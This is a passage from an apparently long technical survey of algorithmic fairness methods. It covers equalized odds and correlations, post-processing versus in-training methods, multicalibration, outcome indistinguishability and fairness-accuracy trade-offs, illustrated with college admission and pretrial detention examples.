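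The proof reduces a hard learning problem to a fairness problem. One group's data come from a problem for which no efficient method is known to beat guessing. The other group has only two kinds of people, in numbers chosen so that a good predictor has to classify them accurately. Equalized odds then requires the predictor to be accurate for the first group too, which would solve the hard problem. Real data need not look like this, so the theorem rules out a fast method that always works, but not fast methods that usually work.

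Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggested a weaker criterion, equalized correlations. In the notation used earlier, with S for score, G for group and Y for label, it requires

Cov(S, G) = Cov(S, Y) × Cov(Y, G) / Var(Y)

The condition allows the score to be correlated with group only as much as their correlations with the label imply. For a linear score, the condition is a single linear equation in the weights, so a computer can find the best solution quickly. If the features, group and label are jointly normal, a linear score that meets the condition also satisfies equalized odds. In the example with 1,000 borrowers, the condition forces the weight on group to zero, so the score depends only on X.

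Correcting the score after training works again under this criterion. The best linear score that satisfies it can always be calculated from the best unconstrained linear score and the person's group, so the correction loses no more accuracy than the criterion itself requires.

Equalized correlations is a weaker guarantee than equal error rates. For a yes-or-no label, it is equivalent to requiring the net imbalance δ_B in Elzayn and Goldin's identity to be zero, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. It also constrains only average scores, so error rates at a particular threshold may still differ.

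### Changing the data or the learner

Some methods change the data before training. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gave an early algorithm for the fair representation learning described earlier. It searches for new descriptions of people that are equally common in each group but keep as much as possible of the original records and of the information that helps predict the label. Others can reuse these descriptions for different tasks. Zemel and colleagues designed the method to combine individual fairness with demographic parity, so it does not generally produce equal error rates.

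Another approach is to train a separate classifier for each group. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, gave an extreme example in which a feature predicts success in one group and failure in the other. A single linear rule gives the feature the same weight for everyone, so it cannot do better than chance in both groups, even if group membership is one of its inputs. They proved that for linear rules and for decision trees of limited size, in the worst case, using one classifier for two groups raises the error rate by at least 25 percentage points.

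In their method, the learner produces several classifiers for each group, each accepting a different number of people. The designer then picks one per group to minimise a joint loss that combines errors with a measure of unfairness. For small groups, the learner also uses data from other groups but gives it less weight. The method was tested on 47 datasets, using the first yes-or-no feature in each in place of a sensitive one. It improved performance on many datasets and worsened it on far fewer.

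Dwork and colleagues warn against putting too much weight on equality in the joint loss. If the difference between two groups' error rates counts for more than their total, the designer can lower the loss by making the better-served group worse off. They compare this to a teacher who closes the gap between two groups of pupils by deliberately teaching the stronger one badly. The law can also be an obstacle, because some jurisdictions forbid using different rules for different groups in decisions such as hiring.

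*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) avoids this obstacle with a method that needs to know people's groups only during training. It works with any learner that can use a separate penalty for each possible mistake. In every round, the algorithm measures how far the current classifier departs from equalized odds, adjusts the penalties and retrains. If the classifier accepts too many of group A's non-completers, for example, the penalty for accepting one rises in the next round, while the penalty for accepting a non-completer from group B falls. The final system picks one of the classifiers from these rounds at random for each decision.

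Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough data and rounds, the system's error comes close to the lowest that any fair mixture of the available classifiers can achieve. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the proof assumes that the learner can find the best classifier for any set of costs. Finding the best linear classifier is intractable in the worst case, so in practice people use learners that find good approximations.

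The method can enforce demographic parity or equalized odds, but not calibration or predictive parity, because those compare people whom the classifier itself has selected. Its tolerance limits how far each group can be from the overall average. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, points out that a tolerance of 5 points can therefore leave two groups 10 points apart.

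### Comparing the methods

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with post-processing on four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people, including ProPublica's. Their method did at least as well throughout. Post-processing removed the differences between groups but sometimes made more errors than their method at a similar level of fairness, as one would expect from the counterexample.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argued that comparisons of this kind had often put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers usually required it to equalise error rates exactly but allowed small differences for other methods, which often also started from better models.

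To remove the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for each group within any chosen tolerance. In one of their examples, a tolerance of five percentage points made random decisions unnecessary. To remove the second, they took models that other methods had trained to be fair and reset each group's threshold to maximise accuracy alone. This step, which they call unprocessing, showed how good the underlying scores were. They then chose the model with the most accurate scores and post-processed it.

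They trained about 11,000 models, using ordinary learners, fair representations, the reductions method and other methods. Most of the data came from a large American census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people for each task, such as predicting income or employment. At every level of fairness, the single most accurate model, once post-processed, was at least as accurate as every other model, within the margin of error. Fair representations could be very fair but lost a lot of accuracy. The main version of the reductions method did much better, but took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

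In three of the five census tasks, the model with the most accurate scores came from a method designed to make models fairer. These methods helped by producing better scores, which post-processing could then use at any level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the methods' extra computing time may explain part of the improvement.

These results are consistent with the counterexample, which requires a learner that discards useful information. The best models in the comparison used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees to produce a detailed score. With hundreds of thousands of records in simple tables, such scores are probably close to the true probabilities, in which case the theorem of Hardt and colleagues applies. Post-processing may have done worse in the older comparison because the datasets were much smaller and some of the models used logistic regression,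 which is more restricted. Post-processing is therefore the better starting point for a designer who has a detailed score and is allowed to use people's groups. The case for fairness in training is much stronger when a system produces only yes-or-no answers or is not allowed to use group membership.

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) used two sets of face photographs and two tabular datasets. They trained models specifically for later post-processing so that an operator could change the tolerance without retraining, for instance when the law changes. Their method learns features that move people closer to the fairest classifier's thresholds when the decisions about them depend on the tolerance.

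Sakata and Fukuchi scored each method by how much of the range of possible accuracy and fairness it covered, with higher scores being better. On one set of photographs, their method scored 0.82 and ordinary post-processing 0.73. On a table of American incomes, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.79. A method that enforces fairness throughout training beat theirs on two of the four datasets but did worse than ordinary post-processing on the other two. They tested only demographic parity and left equalized odds for later work.

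### Decisions that arrive one at a time

All these methods assume that future cases will resemble the training data. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, studied systems that keep learning as cases arrive and the population changes. Each system chooses among several predictors that each satisfy equalized odds on their own. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee both equalized odds and performance close to that of the best predictor.

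For example, suppose a lender refuses everyone at first, because most early applicants default, and later accepts everyone, because most later ones repay. Each policy satisfies equalized odds. But if a larger share of group A's good borrowers than group B's applied early, the lender will have refused a larger share of them overall. If the algorithm ignores group membership, the theorem holds even when the groups are equally large and have the same number of positive and negative labels. Using group membership does not remove the problem in general.

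Blum and colleagues found that the system can still meet a different criterion, which requires only that the total error rate be the same in each group. It can do this by running a separate copy of a standard algorithm for each group. Each copy gradually relies more on the predictors that have made fewer mistakes. This works because the algorithm does about as well as the best single predictor and no better. Algorithms that adapt faster can beat that predictor, but may do so for only one group.

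## Calibration for many overlapping groups

Methods for equalising error rates compare groups listed in advance, usually by race or by sex. A predictor can treat both races alike and both sexes alike, yet treat black women very differently from black men. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

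### Fair to each group, unfair to their intersections

Suppose 400 people apply for a job: 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. The employer accepts all the black men, all the white women and nobody else. The acceptance rate is 50% for black applicants, white applicants, men and women, so the employer satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex. If half of the people in each subgroup are qualified, the employer also satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex, even though it rejects all the black women, including the 50 who are qualified.

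Milder versions of this also occur unintentionally. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods, including post-processing, often meet their constraints for single attributes but treat groups defined by combinations of attributes quite unequally.

An auditor could check the intersections too, but if any combination of 20 yes-or-no attributes can define a group, there are about a million groups. The main obstacle is finding the worst-treated group among them. Collecting enough data is much easier, because the amount needed grows with the number of attributes and not with the number of groups. An auditor who looks for a group with an unusual acceptance rate is in effect looking for a simple rule that predicts, from people's protected attributes, whom the classifier accepts. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent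 to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule somewhat better than chance without assuming that any rule is perfect. In the worst case, no known method solves it quickly, even for groups as simple as "black and female and over 40". Woodworth and colleagues had already shown that training a predictor with nearly equal error rates can be intractable, and the result from Kearns and colleagues shows that merely checking a predictor can be intractable too when there are enough subgroups.

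The equivalence is also encouraging, because people routinely solve hard learning problems with methods that usually work. Kearns and colleagues built a training procedure that uses simple regressions to search for mistreated subgroups. In each round, an "auditor" program looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a "learner" program retrains the classifier to reduce it. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the resulting classifier had roughly equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of those attributes could define, and still made useful predictions.

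No imperfect classifier can have equal error rates for every possible subgroup, just as no imperfect score can be calibrated for all of them. Kearns and colleagues therefore apply their fairness requirement only to groups that a fairly simple rule can identify.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently applied the same idea to calibration. They wanted to rule out calibrated scores that work like redlining, such as when a lender gives everyone in some community the same low score and works on predicting better elsewhere. The lender has no excuse for missing members who would have repaid and whom a simple rule could have identified.

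A score is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated in each of them. For a tolerance α, this requires

|P(Y = 1 | S = v, person in g) − v| ≤ α, for every group g in the collection and every score v

The definition exempts a share α of each group, because nobody can reliably estimate a rate from a handful of people. The groups can overlap and need not involve race or sex. A collection might contain every group defined by the values of four features in a person's record. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 77,520 such groups.

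The algorithm for learning a multicalibrated score is simple:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from the scores of an existing model.
2. Divide the range of scores into narrow bands. For each group in the collection and each band, take the members of the group whose scores fall in that band. Call these people a cell.
3. Skip cells that contain very few people. In each of the others, compare the average score with the share of people who have a positive label.
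4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in the cell. Cut off any score that would go below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat until every cell passes, then give everyone in the same band the band's average score.

A college has given each of its 400 applicants a score of 0.5. The collection of groups contains group A, group B, men, women and the four intersections.

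| | Complete the course | Score before | Score after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in group A | 70 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 25 | 21 |
| Women in group A | 30 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Men in group B | 30 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Women in group B | 70 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 200 of 400 | | | 100 | 96 |

At first, a score of 0.5 is calibrated for group A, group B, men and women, since half of each complete the course. The algorithm then checks the men in group A, finds that 70% of them complete it, and raises their scores by 0.2. Group A is now no longer calibrated at 0.5, because the members who still have that score are all women, and only 30% of them complete the course. Three more corrections fix the remaining cells and bring the total squared error down to 84.

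Since each correction can upset other groups, one might expect the algorithm to go round in circles. It can't, because every correction lowers the total squared error. If a cell contains n people and their scores are too low by δ on average, adding δ to each score changes the sum of squared errors by

Σ(Y − S)² − Σ(Y − S − δ)² = 2δ × Σ(Y − S) − nδ² = 2nδ² − nδ² = nδ²

In the table this is 100 × 0.2² = 4. The same holds when the scores are too high, and cutting off scores at 0 and 1 never increases the squared error.

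The error can never fall below zero, so the corrections must end. Suppose every group contains at least a tenth of the population, and the algorithm corrects only errors above 0.1 in cells that hold at least 1% of their group. Each correction then lowers the average squared error by at least 0.001 × 0.1², or 0.00001. The starting score of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, so there can be at most 25,000 corrections if the algorithm measures every rate exactly. This limit does not depend on the number of groups. Searching for a bad cell does take longer when there are more groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that speeding up the search is again equivalent to weak agnostic learning.

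Their result also means that a designer can multicalibrate any existing model with almost no increase in squared error, which is not true of equalized odds. The resulting model is more complicated, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out. The designer can save the corrections as a list and apply them in sequence to each new person's prediction, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

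In practice, a designer has only a sample of past cases, and a search through thousands of cells will turn up some that look wrong by chance. The usual safeguards against this assume that the designer chose all the comparisons beforehand, but here each correction changes which people share a score and so determines what the algorithm checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues solved this problem with differential privacy. The algorithm submits its current average for a cell and learns whether it is close enough. If it isn't, the algorithm also receives a slightly noisy estimate of the right value. These answers reveal little about any one person in the sample, so the corrections cannot depend much on chance patterns in it.

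Multicalibration still needs a lot of data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many cases even with the best possible method, and at least 128 times as many with earlier methods that avoided checking groups one by one. The same paper shows that measuring the multicalibration error of somebody else's predictor can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one, which complicates audits by regulators.

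### Outcomes that nobody can tell from real ones

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret because, as Viganò and colleagues stressed, nobody can repeat one person's case and count the outcomes. There may be no identical people to count either, since a detailed enough record fits only one person. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed judging scores by using them to simulate outcomes. Each person's simulated outcome is the result of tossing a coin that lands heads with probability equal to their score. The scores are good if nobody can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

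"Nobody" here means no test in a chosen class. A test is a program that looks at a person's record and an outcome, and either accepts or rejects. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if

|P(test accepts, real outcome) − P(test accepts, simulated outcome)| ≤ ε, for every test in the class

One test of the college's first set of scores accepts if the applicant is a man from group A, has a score of 0.5 and completed the course. With real outcomes the test accepts 70 of the 400 applicants, or 17.5%. With simulated outcomes it accepts about 50, or 12.5%. The difference of five percentage points shows that the scores are wrong. It equals the cell's share of applicants, 25%, times the error in their scores, 0.2, so the predictor fails a test like this one exactly when the cell needs correcting. Dwork and colleagues used this connection to prove that multicalibration is equivalent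 to outcome indistinguishability for tests that can see the score. The equivalence requires a matching collection of groups, and the tolerances differ slightly.

The faults an auditor can detect depend on the auditor's access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing predictions of five-year survival with one of four levels of access. At the first level, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees each patient's predicted chance of survival. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, including invented ones, and at the fourth, it can read the code. The second level corresponds to multicalibration and is roughly the access that ProPublica had to COMPAS. A fairly simple predictor can always pass at that level. At the third and fourth levels, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, in some cases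 no efficient predictor can pass, even though every test is quick to run. An auditor who can query a system can therefore catch faults that records of its past predictions would never reveal. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the systems that produce them.

A predictor can pass every feasible test and still be wrong about everyone. If half of a population is certain to repay a loan and half is certain to default, but no feasible computation can tell which half a person belongs to, then a score of 0.5 for everybody can't be distinguished from the true probabilities. Passing these tests seems the right standard for a lender, who cannot fairly be blamed for missing a pattern that nobody could have found, but it is less reassuring to a person who was certain to repay.

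Multicalibration also partly answers Hu's objection that a score's meaning depends on how one classifies the person. If the collection of groups includes race, sex, age and their combinations, and the resulting groups are large enough, a multicalibrated score of 0.8 means about an 80% chance of the outcome under all of these descriptions. It may still mean something else under a description that the collection leaves out.

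### Similar treatment without a supplied metric

Individual fairness needed an externally supplied metric, and nobody had a convincing way to get one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that in many applications the true probabilities could serve as the metric. The distance between two people would then be the difference in their probabilities of a positive label. Nobody observes these probabilities, but multicalibration can enforce part of the idea using only recorded outcomes.

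Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 30% chance of completing the course, and the college gives half of them a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.4 for no good reason. The college can still pass an ordinary calibration check if it also gives 0.2 to 500 people with a 10% chance and 0.4 to 500 people with a 50% chance. Overall, 20% of people with the lower score and 40% of people with the higher score will then complete the course. But if the 1,000 applicants are one of the groups in the collection, a check within that group will show that 30% complete the course at either score. To pass, the college has to give them all about the same score, even though no arbiter has said that they are alike.

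Multicalibration protects identifiable groups rather than each pair of people, so it is weaker than the constraint in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It also defines similarity by the label. Society can choose the label and the groups, but the data then determine who is similar, whereas a public metric would let society overrule the data. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) keeps the external metric but relaxes the constraint. Its learner can obtain the distances between only a limited number of pairs, and the system must treat similar subpopulations similarly if they belong to a chosen collection.

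### What multicalibration leaves out

Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and because it includes calibration within groups, the usual conflict between calibration and equal error rates applies. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because nobody knows the outcomes in advance. In their example, a forecaster gives every day of a ten-day period an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, but the mayor of the first city complains that its sunny days were as sunny as the other city's and yet were given a much higher chance of rain. They make the same point about Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genetic test should not understate an Ashkenazi customer's risk to equalise false positives, but it should not rely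 on ancestry alone.

A user who wants equal error rates can adjust the decisions afterwards. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives a way to do this for intersecting groups without retraining the model. On census data from Pennsylvania, with groups defined by sex and race, the method quickly came close to satisfying its constraints, even starting from an ordinary model with no guarantee of multicalibration.

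Groups outside the collection get no protection. If the college had listed only group A, group B, men and women, its original score of 0.5 for everyone would have passed. Groups too small to measure are also unprotected, as are people whose merits the records don't capture. If a lender knows only which community people live in, it can give everyone in the same community the same score and be perfectly multicalibrated.

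The most serious gap in multicalibration is that it does not correct biased labels. If the police patrol one group more heavily than another, a multicalibrated score based on arrests will reproduce the difference, both overall and in every subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only discrimination that arises while a system learns from data, not unfairness in the data.

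Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, asked whether a designer could instead predict outcomes in a fairer world, using only outcomes from the real one. The answer depends on how the two worlds are related. Suppose that in the fairer world, everyone in a disadvantaged group would have a chance of success 0.2 higher, up to a maximum of 1. If everyone in the group now has a 0.5 chance, their average chance in the fairer world is 0.7. If half are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, it is only 0.6, because those already certain to succeed gain nothing. The recorded outcomes look the same in both cases, so no amount of data can determine which average is right.

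Other corrections avoid this problem. In the college's original groups, 50% of group A and 20% of group B complete the course. One could leave group A's chances alone and replace each chance p in group B with 0.375 + 0.625p. The average in group B then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, no matter how the individual chances are spread out. Dwork and colleagues proved that, once someone has specified what the fairer world would look like, a designer can learn multicalibrated scores for it exactly when the correction is insensitive, in this way, to whether individual outcomes are uncertain or already determined.

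### Experiments on multicalibration

Ordinary training may already do much of what the algorithm does. If a model's scores are wrong for an identifiable group, correcting them would lower its error, so a flexible model trained to minimize error should leave few such mistakes. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops this argument for large networks.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration in practice, running about 40,000 experiments with ten models on eight datasets of tables, images and text. The models ranged from simple decision trees to a language model with 90 million parameters. The groups included combinations such as college graduates over 40. Multicalibration algorithms need data that the model has not trained on, so the researchers let ordinary training use that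 data too, to make the comparison fair.

Hansen and colleagues found that well-calibrated models were usually fairly well multicalibrated too, without any correction. Multicalibration algorithms helped poorly calibrated models, but simpler methods that ignore groups sometimes worked just as well. One of these is isotonic regression, which matches scores to observed frequencies while keeping people in the same order. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that isotonic regression beat setting data aside for multicalibration on some tasks.

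Later results are more favourable to the algorithms. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) tested a method that works without sorting scores into bands. The corrected models had lower multicalibration error than the uncorrected model on all but one dataset. On that dataset, the uncorrected model's error was already low, which fits what Hansen and colleagues found.

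The largest test comes from Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company uses on hundreds of models. Meta's engineers had trouble listing the groups to protect, so the method needs only a list of features. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's predictions to find regions where the predictions are off, corrects those predictions, and repeats until the error on held-out data stops falling. In live trials, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits one curve to everybody's scores, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved log loss (a standard measure of prediction error) for 88.7%, overall calibration for 86.0%, and a measure of how well the model picks out positive cases for 76.7%.

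These results conflict with the earlier study less than they seem to. Setting data aside does little harm at a company with as much data as Meta, and Platt scaling is easier to beat than a model retrained on all the data. Tax and colleagues also did not mainly measure fairness. All three measures on the internal platform are averages over everyone the model scores, so a model could improve on all three while its predictions for a small group got worse.

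## Why a fairness constraint can cost accuracy

Most fairness criteria reduce accuracy because they limit which predictors a designer can choose. The most accurate predictor that meets a criterion can at best match the most accurate predictor overall, and it does worse whenever no predictor that meets the criterion achieves the lowest possible error. Multicalibration is an exception, because a designer can achieve it with almost no increase in squared error.

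The college's original entry test is wrong about 20% of completers and 20% of non-completers in both groups. If the college admits everyone who passed, it makes 400 mistakes among its 2,000 applicants, and no rule based on the test result and group makes fewer. Admitting everyone who passed also satisfies equalized odds, so requiring equalized odds doesn't reduce accuracy here. Requiring demographic parity raises the number of mistakes to 508, because the most accurate way to satisfy it is to admit all 320 people who passed in group B and a random 320 of the 500 who passed in group A.

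The argument assumes that the data are fixed and that the learner has already found the best predictor. But a fairness criterion may push a lender to collect better records. Learning algorithms also often fail to find the best predictor in practice, which may be why methods designed for fairness sometimes produced the most accurate scores in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. Finally, accuracy means agreement with the recorded label, so if the label is biased, predicting it less well may not be a loss.

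Under Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, a more accurate score has a smaller net total of miscalibration and imbalance. This is also consistent with the argument, because forcing one kind of unfairness to zero can still make the predictions less accurate.

Finally, the goal in this argument is accuracy, but courts care about how their mistakes affect people, and some mistakes are worse than others.

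### One threshold or several

Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore measured a rule by the violent crime it prevents, minus the cost of detaining people. Let p be a defendant's risk of committing a violent crime if released, let D be 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 if not, and let c be the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes. The utility of a rule is

average over all defendants of D × (p − c)

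Detaining someone raises this average exactly when p is above c, so the best rule applies the same threshold, c, to everyone. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25.

Under demographic parity, the court has to detain the same share of each group. It does best by detaining the riskiest people in each, but if one group has a larger share of high-risk people, the risk cut-off for that group will be higher. In Broward County, the police later rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that if c were 0.25, the court would best achieve demographic parity there by detaining white defendants with a risk above 16% and black defendants with a risk above 31%.

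Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a court detains four people with a 10% risk and releases nine people from the same group with a 60% risk. On average, 3.6 of the four are harmless, and so are 3.6 of the nine. If the court swaps them, the false positive rate stays the same, but the expected number of detainees who would have committed a violent crime rises from 0.4 to 5.4. The court holds five more people and prevents five more crimes, which is worthwhile for any c below 1. The court can keep making such swaps until it detains everyone above some threshold in each group, and the thresholds that equalise false positive rates usually differ between groups.

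All this assumes that every violent crime is equally bad and that detention does the same harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that relaxing these assumptions would change the theorem little. If jailing a parent of young children did more harm, for example, the threshold would be higher for parents, but it would still not depend on race as such. Their measure also leaves out long-term effects, such as what jail does to a neighbourhood, and these could change the answer much more.

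To estimate the loss in practice, they used their own model of violent rearrest and the 3,377 Broward defendants. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants. For each fairness criterion, they found the thresholds that prevented the most crime, and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test sets.

| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
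|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that a court with a single threshold would have released the person. Under demographic parity, 17 of every 100 detainees are in jail in place of riskier people whom the court releases. The court could meet the fairness constraint without the extra crime, but it would have to detain more people. The percentages depend on the 30% detention rate and on treating rearrest as a measure of crime.

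### Equal selection rates under perfect prediction

Better prediction would not remove the cost of demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a predictor satisfies it, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

If a college selects a share s of a group with base rate p, its error rate for that group is at least |p − s|, because s and p can differ only through mistakes. Demographic parity makes s the same in both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least |p_A − s| + |p_B − s|. This sum is the distance from p_A to s and then to p_B, so it is at least the direct distance, |p_A − p_B|.

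For the college, the base rates are 50% and 20%, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. Since the groups are equally large, at least 15% of all decisions are wrong, even if the college knows exactly who will complete the course. In the earlier example, a college with perfect information took 350 people from each group and reached this minimum, making 300 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. Any selection rate between 20% and 50% gives the same total and changes only how the mistakes are divided between the groups. They are all in group A at 20% and all in group B at 50%.

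Demographic parity increases the error rate more when more information is available. It raises the rate from 20% to about 25% with the entry test, and from zero to 15% with perfect information.

At least one group must have an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more, but the overall error rate can still be low if that group is small. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, a college with perfect information could admit half of each group and be wrong about 30% of group B but only 1.5% of all applicants. By the same proof, a tolerance helps in proportion to its size, so if selection rates may differ by 10 points, the college's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 points instead of 30.

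Equalized odds has no such minimum loss of accuracy, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. The same is true of accuracy parity, which requires only that the overall error rate be the same in each group. As prediction improves for every group, the accuracy lost by imposing either criterion shrinks towards zero.

### When one group is harder to predict

Until then, the cost depends on the group that is hardest to predict. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proved a general bound for any kind of cost that cannot be negative. Let L be the lowest average cost that any rule can achieve for the harder group, and let r be the other group's average cost divided by the harder group's. If r is at most 1,

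overall cost ≥ r × L

When the groups have equal costs, r is 1 and the bound follows directly, because the overall cost equals the harder group's cost, which cannot be below L. The college's improved test misclassified 10% of group A and 20% of group B, or 15% overall. If the error rates must be equal, the overall error rate is at least 20%. The bound is loose when the costs are unequal. At the original error rates, r is 0.5, so the bound is 10%, well below the actual 15%.

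The theorem assumes that even the best possible rule makes mistakes about the harder group, as is usual in practice. Than proves the same bound for designers who can choose only among certain models. L is then the lowest loss any of those models can achieve for the group, so a more flexible model may lower L and reduce the accuracy lost by requiring equality.

Equal error rates are only one possible compromise. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026) try to describe every compromise that could be reasonable. They represent each algorithm by its error in group A and its error in group B. One algorithm dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the errors is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable error pairs that no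 other achievable pair dominates. Whether people care about total error, the worse-off group or mainly the gap, they would all choose from this frontier, though they might choose different points.

For the college with the improved test, the frontier runs from error rates of 10% for group A and 20% for group B to 20% for both. The college can treat the groups separately and already predicts as well as it can for each, so it can equalize the error rates only by making more mistakes about group A.

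A fairness constraint can do even more harm when the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose the best prediction is wrong for 10% of clear cases and 40% of borderline cases, whichever group they come from. In group A, 80% of cases are clear, and in group B only 20% are, so the error rates are 16% in group A and 34% in group B. The designer can narrow this gap only by making predictions about clear cases less accurate, since clear cases make up more of group A. Reversing a random 37.5% of those predictions raises their error rate to 40%, the same as for borderline cases. Both groups then have an error rate of 40%, which is higher than either had before.

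Other conflicts involve a trade-off between groups. Suppose the college must use one cut-off for both groups on the earlier test, which understates group B's ability by 10 points, and the groups are otherwise alike. The best cut-off is 70 for group A and 60 for group B. Between these cut-offs, the college can make better decisions about one group only by making worse ones about the other, and at some point in that range the error rates are equal. A cut-off of 80 would be worse than 70 for both groups, so no concern for equality could justify it.

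Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if each group has the lower error under the algorithm that is best for it, as with the two cut-offs. Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other. They proved that with group-balanced inputs, the frontier contains only trade-offs between one group's accuracy and the other's. With group-skewed inputs, it also includes trade-offs that narrow the gap in error without improving either group's predictions. Skew is likely when the same measurement is noisier for one group, as when medical spending predicts the health needs of white patients better than those of black patients.

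People disagree about the moral question of whether anyone should move along that stretch. In a 2007 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs even when a less equal alternative would have made someone better off and nobody worse off.

A regulator often cannot choose the algorithm but can restrict the information it uses, leaving the operator to maximise accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that if the other inputs are group-balanced, every regulator they consider would prefer some other restriction to a ban on using group membership. If the operator may use group membership, every such regulator would also prefer some other restriction to a ban on any other input that could change a decision, such as test scores in admissions. These results assume that the regulator has subtler options than a ban, such as requiring the operator to use coarse categories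 or add noise. Where the law forbids the use of race, as it now does in American college admissions, some regulators could reasonably want to exclude test scores.

### Finding the frontier with limited data

The frontier describes what is possible for a designer who knows exactly how features, labels and groups are related. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) asked what changes when the designer has only a sample. They studied two groups whose outcomes depend on the same features in different ways, where the law or the institution requires a single linear formula for both. The designer chooses how much weight to give each group's squared error and tries to minimise the weighted average.

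A small rise in the average error across groups can hide large changes for each group. Suppose the formula has one coefficient, b, and that, leaving out random noise, the error is (b − 1)² in group A and (b + 1)² in group B. A designer who weights the groups equally should choose b = 0, which gives both an error of 1. If the sample leads to b = 0.1 instead, the average error rises by only 1%, but group A's error falls to 0.81 and group B's rises to 1.21. A small change from the best b lowers one group's error by about as much as it raises the other's, so the average barely changes.

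More data reduces the problem slowly. Halving Fallah and colleagues' bound on the distance from the intended point, which holds across the whole frontier, takes about four times as much data in both samples. The best way to divide a limited budget depends on what the designer already knows. A lender that knows the characteristics of all its applicants, but not how many would repay, should collect more repayment records from groups that have more weight in its objective and more varied characteristics. If it does not know those characteristics and the groups differ a lot, it should sample the groups more evenly. These results are for linear formulas and squared error, although similar distortions appear in an extension to logistic regression.

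Than also studied finite samples, in tasks where a perfect rule exists. In the proof, everyone in one group has a negative label. The other group consists of many small categories, at least twice as many as there are training cases, and a coin toss decides the label of each category. At least half of these categories are therefore missing from the training data, and the learner can only guess their labels, so its error rate in that group averages at least 25%.

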